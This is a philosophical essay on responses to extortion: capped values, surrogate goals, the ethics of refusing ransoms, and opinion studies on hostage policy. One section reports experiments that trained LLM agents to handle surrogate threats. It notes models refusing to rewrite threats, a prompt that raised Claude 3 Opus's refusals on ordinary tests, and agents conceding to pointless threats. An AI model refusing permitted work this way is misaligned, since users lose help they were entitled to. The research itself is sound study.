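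Disregard might still be the best choice for an agent that can't keep a commitment but can permanently change its values, and that has no hope of rescuing anyone. I can't think of many agents like that. People fairly often keep policies under pressure but can rarely stop caring about something by deciding to.

### Capping how bad an outcome can count

Stuart Armstrong suggests a less drastic change of values in *Change utility, reduce extortion*. He imagines an AI that maximises a good measure of value with no lower limit, which lets another AI threaten it with unlimited harm. Armstrong would find a level of value so low that the world would almost certainly never reach it unless an AI deliberately caused it to. The first AI would then treat every worse outcome as if it were at that level.

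Armstrong's floor is low enough that floods and epidemics would still count in full, which answers one complaint about using a ceiling against Pascal's mugging. The floor would also limit the size of threats. If Bob's floor is 400 units below the present, Alice gains no extra leverage by torturing more than 400 people, and she might not bother to create the other 600.

But once an outcome has fallen below the floor, Bob has no reason to make it less bad unless he can raise it above the floor again. If Alice is torturing a thousand hostages and he can free only 500, more than 400 will still be tortured, so he sees no point in freeing anyone. Armstrong offers a second version that ranks outcomes below the floor correctly, which would give Bob a reason to free the 500. In that version, a threatener would aim for the floor itself. Slightly worse outcomes must therefore count as less bad than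 the floor, and Bob could prefer 401 tortured hostages to 400. Armstrong acknowledges that the values are weird around that point, but expects the AI almost never to get there by accident.

An extortioner could still threaten Bob in other ways despite the cap. A commenter on Armstrong's post notes that an extortioner could let him become very well off and then threaten to take it all away, which could be an enormous loss even if no outcome counted as very bad. Another reply is that an AI that foresaw this could stop growing until it was safe. That might work, but Bob would be giving up good things because of a threat nobody had yet made.

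### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is the only one of the five designs that protects hostages even when the threatener carries out the threat. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes an agent who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so she may face death threats. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortioner can now threaten to make the sphere unless she pays him. If she refuses and he makes it, she loses something she chose to care about but stays alive.

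Bob could do the same for Alice's hostages. If she can get as much from him by threatening to make a sphere, she doesn't need to create simulated people or seize real ones. Bob still cares about hostages just as much, so he would still rescue them if Alice took some anyway. Baumann tentatively suggests that people already do something similar. Strong reactions to flag burning might serve as a surrogate for concern about the country itself, although nobody seems to have planned this.

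One of Baumann's conditions for this to work is that the surrogate goal must not distract Bob from his other aims, so it should concern something that hardly ever occurs. Better still, Bob could care about a platinum sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. Like disregard, this requires him to distinguish threats from trade, but wrongly detecting a threat does less harm, because he worries needlessly about a sphere instead of abandoning a victim.

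Alice must also have no reason to threaten the hostages in addition to the sphere. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that lets her scale up the threat, such as one under which a larger sphere is worse. She can then raise the stakes by buying more platinum instead of adding a hostage.

Alice also has to believe that Bob cares about the sphere. Once he cares, he has a reason to keep it secret, because telling people invites threats, so Baumann thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. If Alice doesn't believe him, she will threaten the hostages as she would have anyway, and Bob will respond as he would have before, so the surrogate will do no good but will leave the hostages no worse off.

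A further difficulty is that many people usually care about the same hostage. If a child's parents adopt one surrogate and the child's government adopts another, a kidnapper may still prefer to take the child, which puts pressure on all of them at once. Baumann thinks agents with similar concerns would need matching surrogates, and doesn't see how they would all agree on them.

### Why the threatener should be no worse off

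The ideal surrogate is *threatener-neutral*, which means that threats against Bob are exactly as attractive as they were before he adopted it. If torturing the hostages would cost Alice 5, making the sphere should also cost her 5, even if the price of platinum changes. Baumann's reason is that a surrogate that made threats less profitable would give threateners a motive to punish anyone who adopted it. Bob doesn't care about spheres until he has adopted the surrogate, so the punishment would have to fall on something he already cares about, such as the hostages. A surrogate that made threats more profitable would attract more of them.

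In practice only Alice knows what each threat would really cost her. She may have platinum to spare, or fear that her allies would desert her if she tortured anyone. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this by giving the threatener a private payoff from carrying out each threat, *θO* for the original and *θS* for the surrogate. She threatens the sphere if *θS* is greater than *θO*. Let *h* be the probability that she carries out a threat and *T* the badness of the original harm. Adopting the surrogate is then worth

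*h* × *T* × P(*θS* > *θO*)

to Bob. But when the surrogate threat is cheaper for Alice, she can bargain harder. The model puts the resulting loss at

*α*/2 × E[max(*θS* − *θO*, 0)],

where E stands for the average and *α*, between 0 and 1, is how credible her threat is.

In Baumann's example, the two payoffs independently follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and *μ* is how much better the surrogate threat is for Alice on average. The table gives the results for a fully credible threat.

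| *μ* | Chance that Alice threatens the sphere | Bob's expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

A surrogate that is neutral on average therefore fails half the time. To protect the hostages more reliably, Bob has to make the sphere a more attractive target and accept worse terms. With *T* at 1,000, raising *μ* from 2 to 3 is worthwhile if Alice carries out more than about 0.8 per cent of her threats. If Bob gave the hostages' suffering a twenty-fifth of its weight, *T* would be 40, and he would make the same concession only if she carried out more than about 19 per cent. Discounting their suffering would lead him to choose a surrogate that protected them less.

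Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that two of the conditions conflict. People usually learn what someone values by watching what they do. Alice can see Bob spending money to help simulated people, but if the surrogate goal doesn't distract him from his other aims, she will never see him act on it. To convince her, he could waste some money on preventing platinum spheres. Baumann's better solution is available only to advanced AI systems, whose makers could perhaps build them so that anyone could inspect their goals.

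### Objections to surrogate goals

Yudkowsky objects that an agent with a surrogate goal won't want to keep it. Once Bob cares about spheres, he has the same reason to protect them with a second surrogate goal as he had to protect the hostages with the first. He may also want to drop the goal so that nobody can use it against him. Baumann replies that Bob could commit to not changing his goals again, perhaps by coming to value the new ones for their own sake. Baumann admits that it isn't clear how to do this without also blocking changes Bob might have good reason to make. An agent that followed updateless decision theory wouldn't need to change its values, because it could adopt the policy of responding to threats against spheres as if it cared about them.

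A more practical objection is that Bob has a reason to bargain harder once a failed threat can't hurt anyone. One critic imagines a caravan that promises to treat bandits' toy guns as if they were real. Against toy guns, a caravan that always resists gets a payoff of 9 and one that gives in gets 4. Against real guns, the payoffs are −2 and 3. So resisting is the better policy when more than half the bandits carry toys. The caravans' owner may then send out bolder caravans, perhaps without consciously deciding to, and bandits who notice will go back to real guns.

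Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on surrogate goals, replies that this problem is real but avoidable. If an agent changes its own values immediately, the new values guide all its later decisions, including how hard to bargain. People who act through representatives could pay their lawyers according to how well they did in the harmless version of the dispute. The lawyers would then have no reason to listen to a client who begged them never to give in. Oesterheld concedes that the client might respond by hiring a more aggressive lawyer, and that someone who planned to rely on a surrogate in twenty years might make many other decisions differently in the meantime.

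The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem in its research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies. Surrogate goals are one example. The Center asks whether an agent need only make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part, or must also bargain as if it had never expected the other side to take part. The Center also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It may therefore be too late for a government that already has a firm refusal policy to adopt them.

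*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that such agreements become possible in many more games if the players can also promise each other payments. In one version of the game of Chicken, an agreement reduces what each driver loses in a crash from 9 to 2 and leaves neither worse off in any other outcome.

In these results, "better off" refers to the players, and the hostages aren't players. An agreement between Alice and Bob helps the hostages only to the extent that Bob cares about them. If he disregards their suffering, he has nothing to deflect and so no reason to adopt a surrogate.

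### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language-model agents can treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary one. The surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, a restaurant owner, buy a place in its online directory. If he refuses, ScamCo will spend money spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, or burn the same amount in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener would do something pointless, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

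They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it would have answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten text. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
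- The fourth method was the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its conversation reveals that the threat is a surrogate one and no real harm will follow. The caravan's owner faces the same temptation. In the three-step procedure, the conversation in which the model decides whether to pay contains only a threat of real harm.

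Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the models gave in to the surrogate threat with how often they had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure was almost as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested, but GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

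To look for side effects, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody made a threat but the agent could stop some money from burning. An agent that had adopted the surrogate goal too broadly might waste effort on this. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 per cent when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 per cent when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model more often refused to answer, though GPT-4 was unaffected. The other methods had little or no effect on scores.

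The three-step procedure looks the most promising, since it nearly matched fine-tuning and did less damage elsewhere. It also suggests that Bob's agent doesn't need to start caring about anything new. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda makes the general point that an agent only has to be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against what it really values.

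The experiments show that a model can respond in the required way, but not that threateners would switch to the surrogate, because the scenarios had no real threatener who could choose what to threaten. The researchers fine-tuned a model in April 2024 that was far weaker than today's. They told the models to work only for the user and to ignore other people's values, so a hostage would have mattered only if the user cared about them. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to add instructions to correct both problems. Anyone could extort money from an agent that pays people not to bake pizzas, and a surrogate goal wouldn't make this worse.

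### What surrogate goals leave unsolved

Even a perfect surrogate doesn't stop Bob from losing money. If he yields to four threats a year, he still pays Alice 200 units, and she can use the money to hurt people whom the surrogate doesn't protect. Baumann accepts that surrogates don't prevent these losses or stop a malicious agent from growing more powerful, and says that other measures will have to deal with both problems.

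One such measure is a refusal policy. If Bob cared about spheres and also refused every threat, Alice would gain nothing by threatening him, and any threats she still carried out would only create platinum spheres. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate first, so that any punishment for the refusal policy also falls on the surrogate. This combination seems best for the hostages, but it works only if Bob is equally firm about both kinds of threat. If Alice thinks he would let her make a sphere but would give in once he saw a person in pain, she will go back to taking hostages.

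Oesterheld and colleagues mention discouraging this by making the agent less likely to give in to threats against what it originally cared about. Alice would then do better to threaten the sphere. But a threatener who didn't know about the surrogate would still take hostages, and those hostages would be less likely to be released than if Bob had left his policy alone.

A surrogate also can't help when the threatener wants more than the payment. A sadist wants the suffering itself. A group that kidnaps for publicity needs a victim people will read about, and making a platinum sphere would get little news coverage.

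## Judging whether the refuser is callous or wise

Two officials can refuse the same ransom demand, with the same result for the hostage, and one can still be a much better person than the other. Whether a refusal is permissible depends on duties and results, but the refuser's callousness depends more on how she regards the hostage and what she does afterward.

### The charge of callousness

Immanuel Kant taught that a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does the dog no wrong, but damages his own kindness and becomes harder towards people. Most people today would say that he wrongs the dog too, but Kant's worry about the man still seems reasonable, and it applies to anyone who practises disregard. People usually feel sympathy before they know what caused the suffering. Someone who hears a scream feels alarm before learning whether the person fell or is being tortured to extort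 money. A target who wants to feel nothing for hostages has to suppress that alarm until he has checked the cause, and with enough practice he may suppress it for everyone.

Surgeons learn to cut into people calmly, yet most of them still care when their own children graze a knee. This suggests that learning to stay calm about harm in one setting need not make a person callous elsewhere. But the comparison is limited, because a surgeon stays calm for the patient's sake, while a disregarder does so to keep the victim from influencing him.

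Disregard may also spread because the target of a threat decides what counts as leverage, and each case he includes saves him trouble. A prisoner on hunger strike starves himself to influence the prison governor. He isn't a hostage, since he is doing the harm himself, but a governor used to ignoring suffering meant to influence him may not make the distinction. The parents of a real captive also hope their distress will move officials, and an official who wanted to avoid trouble could dismiss that as leverage too.

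Another complaint is that Michael treats Fred's compassion as the thing to fix, when the aliens are the ones torturing a trillion people. If Fred followed Michael's steps, the aliens would not get their surrender, but they would have changed what he cares about, which no ransom could do. In his discussion of Jim and the captain, Williams complained that utilitarianism makes people's conduct depend on other people's projects, and so alienates them from their own convictions. That complaint applies to a target who always yields, because threateners then choose his actions, but it also applies to one who stops caring in response to threats, because he has let them choose his values.

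These complaints apply mainly to people who ignore the hostages' suffering. Someone who refuses to give in to threats but still gives that suffering full weight has given up none of her values, though years of refusing could harden her too.

### Anger and contempt in real refusals

Actual refusals often involve strong feelings about the hostage-takers. Petersen's account of anger and contempt in Israel's hostage policy is part of a wider theory in which anger lowers people's estimates of risk and makes them overconfident in force and eager to punish. Contempt makes them ignore the suffering of the hostage-takers' whole group.

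His clearest example is the prison at Attica, New York, where inmates took 42 guards and staff hostage in 1971. One official who planned the assault later said the planners had agreed that the hostages would be killed if the state retook the prison by force. The inmates had no firearms, but state police and guards went in with shotguns and rifles. Their bullets killed ten of the 38 hostages in the yard, and 29 inmates also died. Officials then blamed the prisoners for the hostages' deaths and falsely claimed that one of them had castrated a guard. Contempt for the captors led to the deaths of hostages who were the guards' own colleagues and for whom nobody felt contempt.

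Petersen finds a similar pattern in Israel's response to the Hamas-led attack of October 2023, in which militants killed more than 1,200 people and abducted about 250. Israel's orders for an offensive in 2025 put the release of the hostages last among six goals. In polls between October 2023 and March 2024, more than 80 per cent of respondents said that the suffering of Palestinian civilians should play little or no role in policy. But the Israeli public still cared about the hostages. In January 2024, 47 per cent of Israeli Jews ranked bringing them home above toppling Hamas, while 42 per cent ranked toppling Hamas first. By September the split was 59 to 32.

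This evidence only partly supports the charge of callousness. The contempt Petersen describes existed before anyone took hostages, so it may explain a readiness to endanger them, but it doesn't show that refusing made anybody callous. He chose two extreme cases to develop a theory, and concedes that the causal role of emotion is less clear in Gaza. A common rival explanation is that Prime Minister Netanyahu needed to keep far-right parties in his coalition. Netanyahu and his supporters said only military pressure would bring the hostages back. A government that claims to be deterring future kidnappers is more believable if it would also accept a deal that freed the hostages and left the kidnappers unpunished.

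### How refusing can be wise

Suppose a kind visitor to a city gives money to child beggars, and the most to those with the worst injuries. Gangs notice this and start injuring children. The visitor's compassion is genuine, but it is now one reason children are losing their hands. Once she understands this, she should stop giving in that way, and she would do so out of compassion.

Aristotle used the term *practical wisdom* for the ability to work out what good motives require in particular circumstances. This includes foreseeing how other people will respond. A target who pays every kidnapper because he can't bear to think of the captive has a good motive but lacks this ability, and other people will suffer as a result.

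But the visitor doesn't have to stop caring about injured children. She could fund a clinic or help the police catch the gangs, and she would have no reason to do either if she had lost her compassion. Aristotle also thought that a virtuous person has the feelings a situation calls for. In the *Rhetoric* he defines pity as pain at a serious harm to someone who doesn't deserve it, and hostages fit that definition. On his view, feeling nothing for them would be a defect even if it were useful.

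Practical wisdom also includes noticing when refusal doesn't deter threats. Someone who turns down a small demand without asking whether refusing will deter anyone is being stubborn, and may be sacrificing the hostage for nothing.

Ordinary compassion also needs correcting when there are many victims. *Who supports hostage recovery?* (Gilbert and Prather, 2026) describes a "collapse of compassion", in which people feel less for victims as their number grows. A wise target therefore has to resist both numbness when a threatener holds a million hostages whose names she doesn't know, and Singer's Rule of Rescue when paying for one captive would endanger many others.

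### Thud, Parfit's father and a regretful official

Thud may be right to refuse the aliens' monstrous demand, but he deserves little credit for it. If he doesn't care about simulated people, he would also have refused if the aliens had demanded one dollar, or if the spheres had come with an off switch.

The father in Parfit's example behaves far worse than Thud while the drug is working, but he took it out of love for his children, and his concern will return when it wears off. His decision to take the drug is a better guide to his character than his behavior under it. If the only available drug had ended his love permanently, the children might have survived with a father who no longer cared what happened to them. Taking it could still have been the right choice, but the children would have suffered a real loss. Michael offers Fred something closer to the permanent drug, without the benefit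 to the victims.

A minister might read a letter from a captive's parents, regretfully refuse the ransom because she has good evidence that paying would lead to more kidnappings, and spend the next month looking for another way to free the captive. She seems the best model of a wise refuser, but her regret doesn't make the decision correct. If her evidence were poor, a colder minister with better evidence could do less harm. Regret is also easy to claim, so we can judge her character better by her month of work.

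### What a justified refusal leaves behind

Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965) helps explain the moral remainder of a justified refusal. Someone who discovers that one of her two conflicting beliefs is false gives it up, but if she acts on one of two conflicting desires, the other may remain and leave her with regret. Williams thought that conflicts between obligations were more like conflicts between desires. The captive still has a real claim on an official who rightly refuses a ransom, and she has left it unmet.

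In *Moral Luck*, Williams described what he called *agent-regret* with the example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Any witness may wish that it hadn't happened, but the driver will feel something more because he was driving. Other people will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, though they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too readily.

Unlike the driver, the refuser did not physically cause the death, since somebody else killed the hostage. But she chose to refuse knowing what might follow, and the driver made no such choice. Her agent-regret seems at least as fitting as his, and it need not involve guilt if the refusal was justified. In Parfit's case of blameless wrongdoing, Clare does something wrong but deserves no blame. The justified refuser's situation is nearly the reverse, because she does something right but still has something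 to make up for.

Rosalind Hursthouse gives virtue ethics' best-known account of such cases in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), where she holds that an action is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. In some dilemmas, which Hursthouse calls tragic, even a virtuous person can't escape a lasting mark on her life. She may make the right decision, but what she does is too terrible to call a good action. Her great pain and regret distinguish her from someone who makes the same choice indifferently.

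Hursthouse also considers people whose own earlier wrongdoing created the dilemma. A man who has promised marriage to two women, both expecting his child, may make the better choice about which one to marry and still deserve no praise. A government that carelessly sent someone into danger, or taught kidnappers to expect money by secretly paying them, is in a similar position when it refuses.

Hursthouse's theory gives limited help to someone deciding whether to refuse, because a virtuous person might pay or might not. She accepts that in some dilemmas two virtuous people could choose differently and both act well. This may be true of some ransoms, but it will not satisfy a captive whose life depends on which of the two is in office.

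### Whether regret matters if it helps nobody

When a hostage dies after a refusal, the outcome for the hostage is the same whether the refuser felt regret or indifference. A consequentialist could even say that regret makes things slightly worse, because it makes the refuser unhappy too.

In practice, regret usually affects what people do. Williams argued in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978) that only politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary are likely to avoid doing them when they aren't. A minister who hates refusing will look harder for a reason not to refuse. Petersen similarly predicts that people who feel responsible for a capture will want to atone, which they can best do by bringing the captive home.

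To isolate regret, suppose that two ministers will act identically for the rest of their lives, and that nobody will ever know that only one of them feels regret. The regretful minister still sees the hostage accurately, as a person with a claim on her, and the other doesn't. Many people mind if a friend secretly despises them, even if the friend always behaves well, so a hostage could reasonably mind the difference between the ministers. But she would surely mind it much less than the torture. If she could choose between a grieving minister and an indifferent one who was 1 per cent more likely to send a rescue team, she would be foolish to choose the grieving one.

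Regret can also do harm. A minister may come to think that feeling terrible is enough, or a threatener may take her distress as a sign that she is about to give in. She might then have good reason to hide it in public and speak openly only to the hostage's family, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether she is wise or callous.

### What a refuser still owes

If the hostages keep their claims, a target who refuses a demand still has responsibilities, plausibly several. How much she owes depends on her resources and on how much others gained from the refusal. A state that refused in order to protect a million travellers owes more than a family that couldn't afford to pay.

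- She should check the threat. She may intend to refuse whatever she finds, but she can't help hostages if she never learns whether they exist, where they are or what is happening to them.
- She should look for a third option, because a reason against paying is seldom a reason against everything else. Gilbert and Prather explain that a 2015 American directive allows the government to communicate with hostage-takers and to help families do so. The much-repeated "no concessions" rule technically covers only government ransoms to designated foreign terrorist organisations. Petersen mentions the deal of 1982 that let the Palestine Liberation Organisation move its headquarters from Beirut to Tunisia. It is unclear whether Israel seriously considered offering Hamas's leaders safe passage out of Gaza in return for the hostages. Such an offer would still have been a concession, but a different one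 from paying for more weapons.
- She should attempt a rescue if it would improve the hostages' chances, since refusing has closed the easiest way out. Often it would not improve them. According to figures that Petersen cites, American special forces tried to rescue 33 Americans held abroad between 2001 and 2015. They recovered four, and five died during the missions.
- She should remove the means of harm, such as unprotected brain scans or easy access to the computers that run them. If she justifies refusal by the need to protect future victims, she can hardly neglect cheaper ways of protecting the same people.
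- She should pursue the threatener. An arrest can deter later threats without requiring a hostage to suffer. But pursuit motivated by anger can easily come before recovery, as it did at Attica.
- She should help survivors and bereaved families, who have borne the cost of a policy meant to benefit others. Hostage International, a charity that has worked with former hostages and their families for more than twenty years, points to gaps in long-term support. Created hostages who survived would need even more help, since they would have no home to return to and might depend on somebody to keep their computers running.

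The threatener owes the hostages far more than the refuser does. That doesn't help them if nobody can catch the threatener, or if the threatener has nothing to compensate them with.

### How people judge refusals

Public opinion affects whether governments keep to a refusal policy, and it gives some idea of whether people see refusers as callous. In three studies of Americans recruited online, Mertes and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the government should never concede to terrorist demands. The 301 people in the initial survey averaged 4.96. When they explained their answers, 32 per cent mentioned deterrence and 43 per cent wanted the government to weigh each case. Only 8.5 per cent mentioned saving the hostages' lives, and only four people mentioned putting themselves in the place of the hostages or their families.

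An experiment suggests that ignorance explains some of this apparent callousness. The researchers randomly varied what 417 other participants read before answering.

| What participants read about concessions | Support for never conceding | How likely they thought a safe release was after a concession |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.50 | 3.17 |
| They make a safe release more likely | 4.46 | 4.06 |
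| They encourage future kidnappings | 5.46 | 3.14 |
| Both facts | 4.80 | 3.87 |

Learning only that concessions help hostages reduced support for refusal by about a point, a moderate effect (*d* = 0.61, or about three-fifths of a standard deviation). Learning only that concessions encourage kidnapping had almost no effect (*d* = −0.03), probably because people already believed it. Many supporters of refusal seem to have assumed that concessions wouldn't save the hostage.

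The last study gave 829 people a detailed case in which captors with a reputation for keeping their word demanded $1 million for a journalist. Support for a policy of refusing to pay averaged 3.79 when the captors would probably spend the money on their communities and 4.32 when they would probably spend it on attacks, a small effect (*f* = 0.18). Participants who read that most citizens wanted to save lives rated payment as more appropriate than those who read that most opposed granting terrorists' demands (4.79 against 4.33), but their support for the policy didn't differ significantly. The odds of backing payment were about four times as high when participants could do so by declining to sign a petition against it as when they had to sign one in favour. That may reflect reluctance to take responsibility, or just reluctance to sign petitions. All three samples leaned liberal, and conservatives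 supported refusal more, so the general public may support it more than these averages suggest.

People also think a hostage is owed less when they find fault with her. *No Man Left Behind?*, a draft paper by Gilbert and Prather (2024), describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 Americans. Participants read about a captured soldier, aid worker, journalist or hiker who had travelled with official approval, without telling the authorities, or against instructions. Across all versions, nearly half blamed the captive somewhat and another quarter blamed the captive completely. Compared with approved travel, going against instructions lowered support for a rescue by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and support for paying a ransom by 0.14. These effects were small, although the one on rescue grew when the mission needed more soldiers. In a pilot with about 1,300 people in 2016, support for a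 rescue was 84 per cent for the most deserving captives and 72 per cent for the others.

Officially, how someone was captured makes no difference under American policy. But in 22 interviews with officials and service members responsible for recovering hostages, Gilbert and Prather found that most interviewees brought it up. "You don't want to blame the victim, but they made a conscious choice," one said. Officials also coached families to present a captive as someone who didn't take unnecessary risks. Such blame could make refusal easier to live with, though several interviewees insisted that they worked equally hard on every case. It would be hard to blame a created hostage, since nobody chooses to be created, but a determined critic could blame Freeman's copies if they remembered agreeing to the scan.

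Approval doesn't show that a refusal is right. In these studies, much of the approval depended on a mistaken belief about what happens to hostages after payment. Approval can also depend on the president's party, which has no bearing on what a hostage is owed. In their 2026 article, Gilbert and Prather report that Republicans support concessions less than Democrats do, and that the gap widens when a president of the other party proposes the policy.

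Related experiments have tested whom people trust. In *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) reported five studies using dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Participants trusted people who refused to kill more than those who would, and gave the refusers more money in economic games. Four further studies with 2,086 participants, by Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), found the same preference. They also tested attitudes to impartiality, meaning willingness to treat strangers' welfare as equal to that of one's own family. Participants preferred a less impartial person as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader. In a 2021 experiment about the pandemic, with 23,929 participants in 22 countries, leaders lost trust by endorsing the sacrifice of some people for others and gained it by endorsing impartial help.

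None of these experiments involved refusing a ransom, and how their findings apply depends on what is demanded. A target who won't shoot the villain's enemy resembles the people whom participants trusted. One who lets a captive die to protect future travellers looks more like someone who sacrifices one to save many, though she kills nobody. People might reasonably want a spouse who would pay their ransom and a minister who would also consider everyone else's safety. The 2016 studies also found that participants placed more trust in someone who endorsed a sacrifice if that person had found the decision difficult. Visible regret may therefore make a refuser seem more trustworthy, which gives officials a reason to show it even if they don't feel it.
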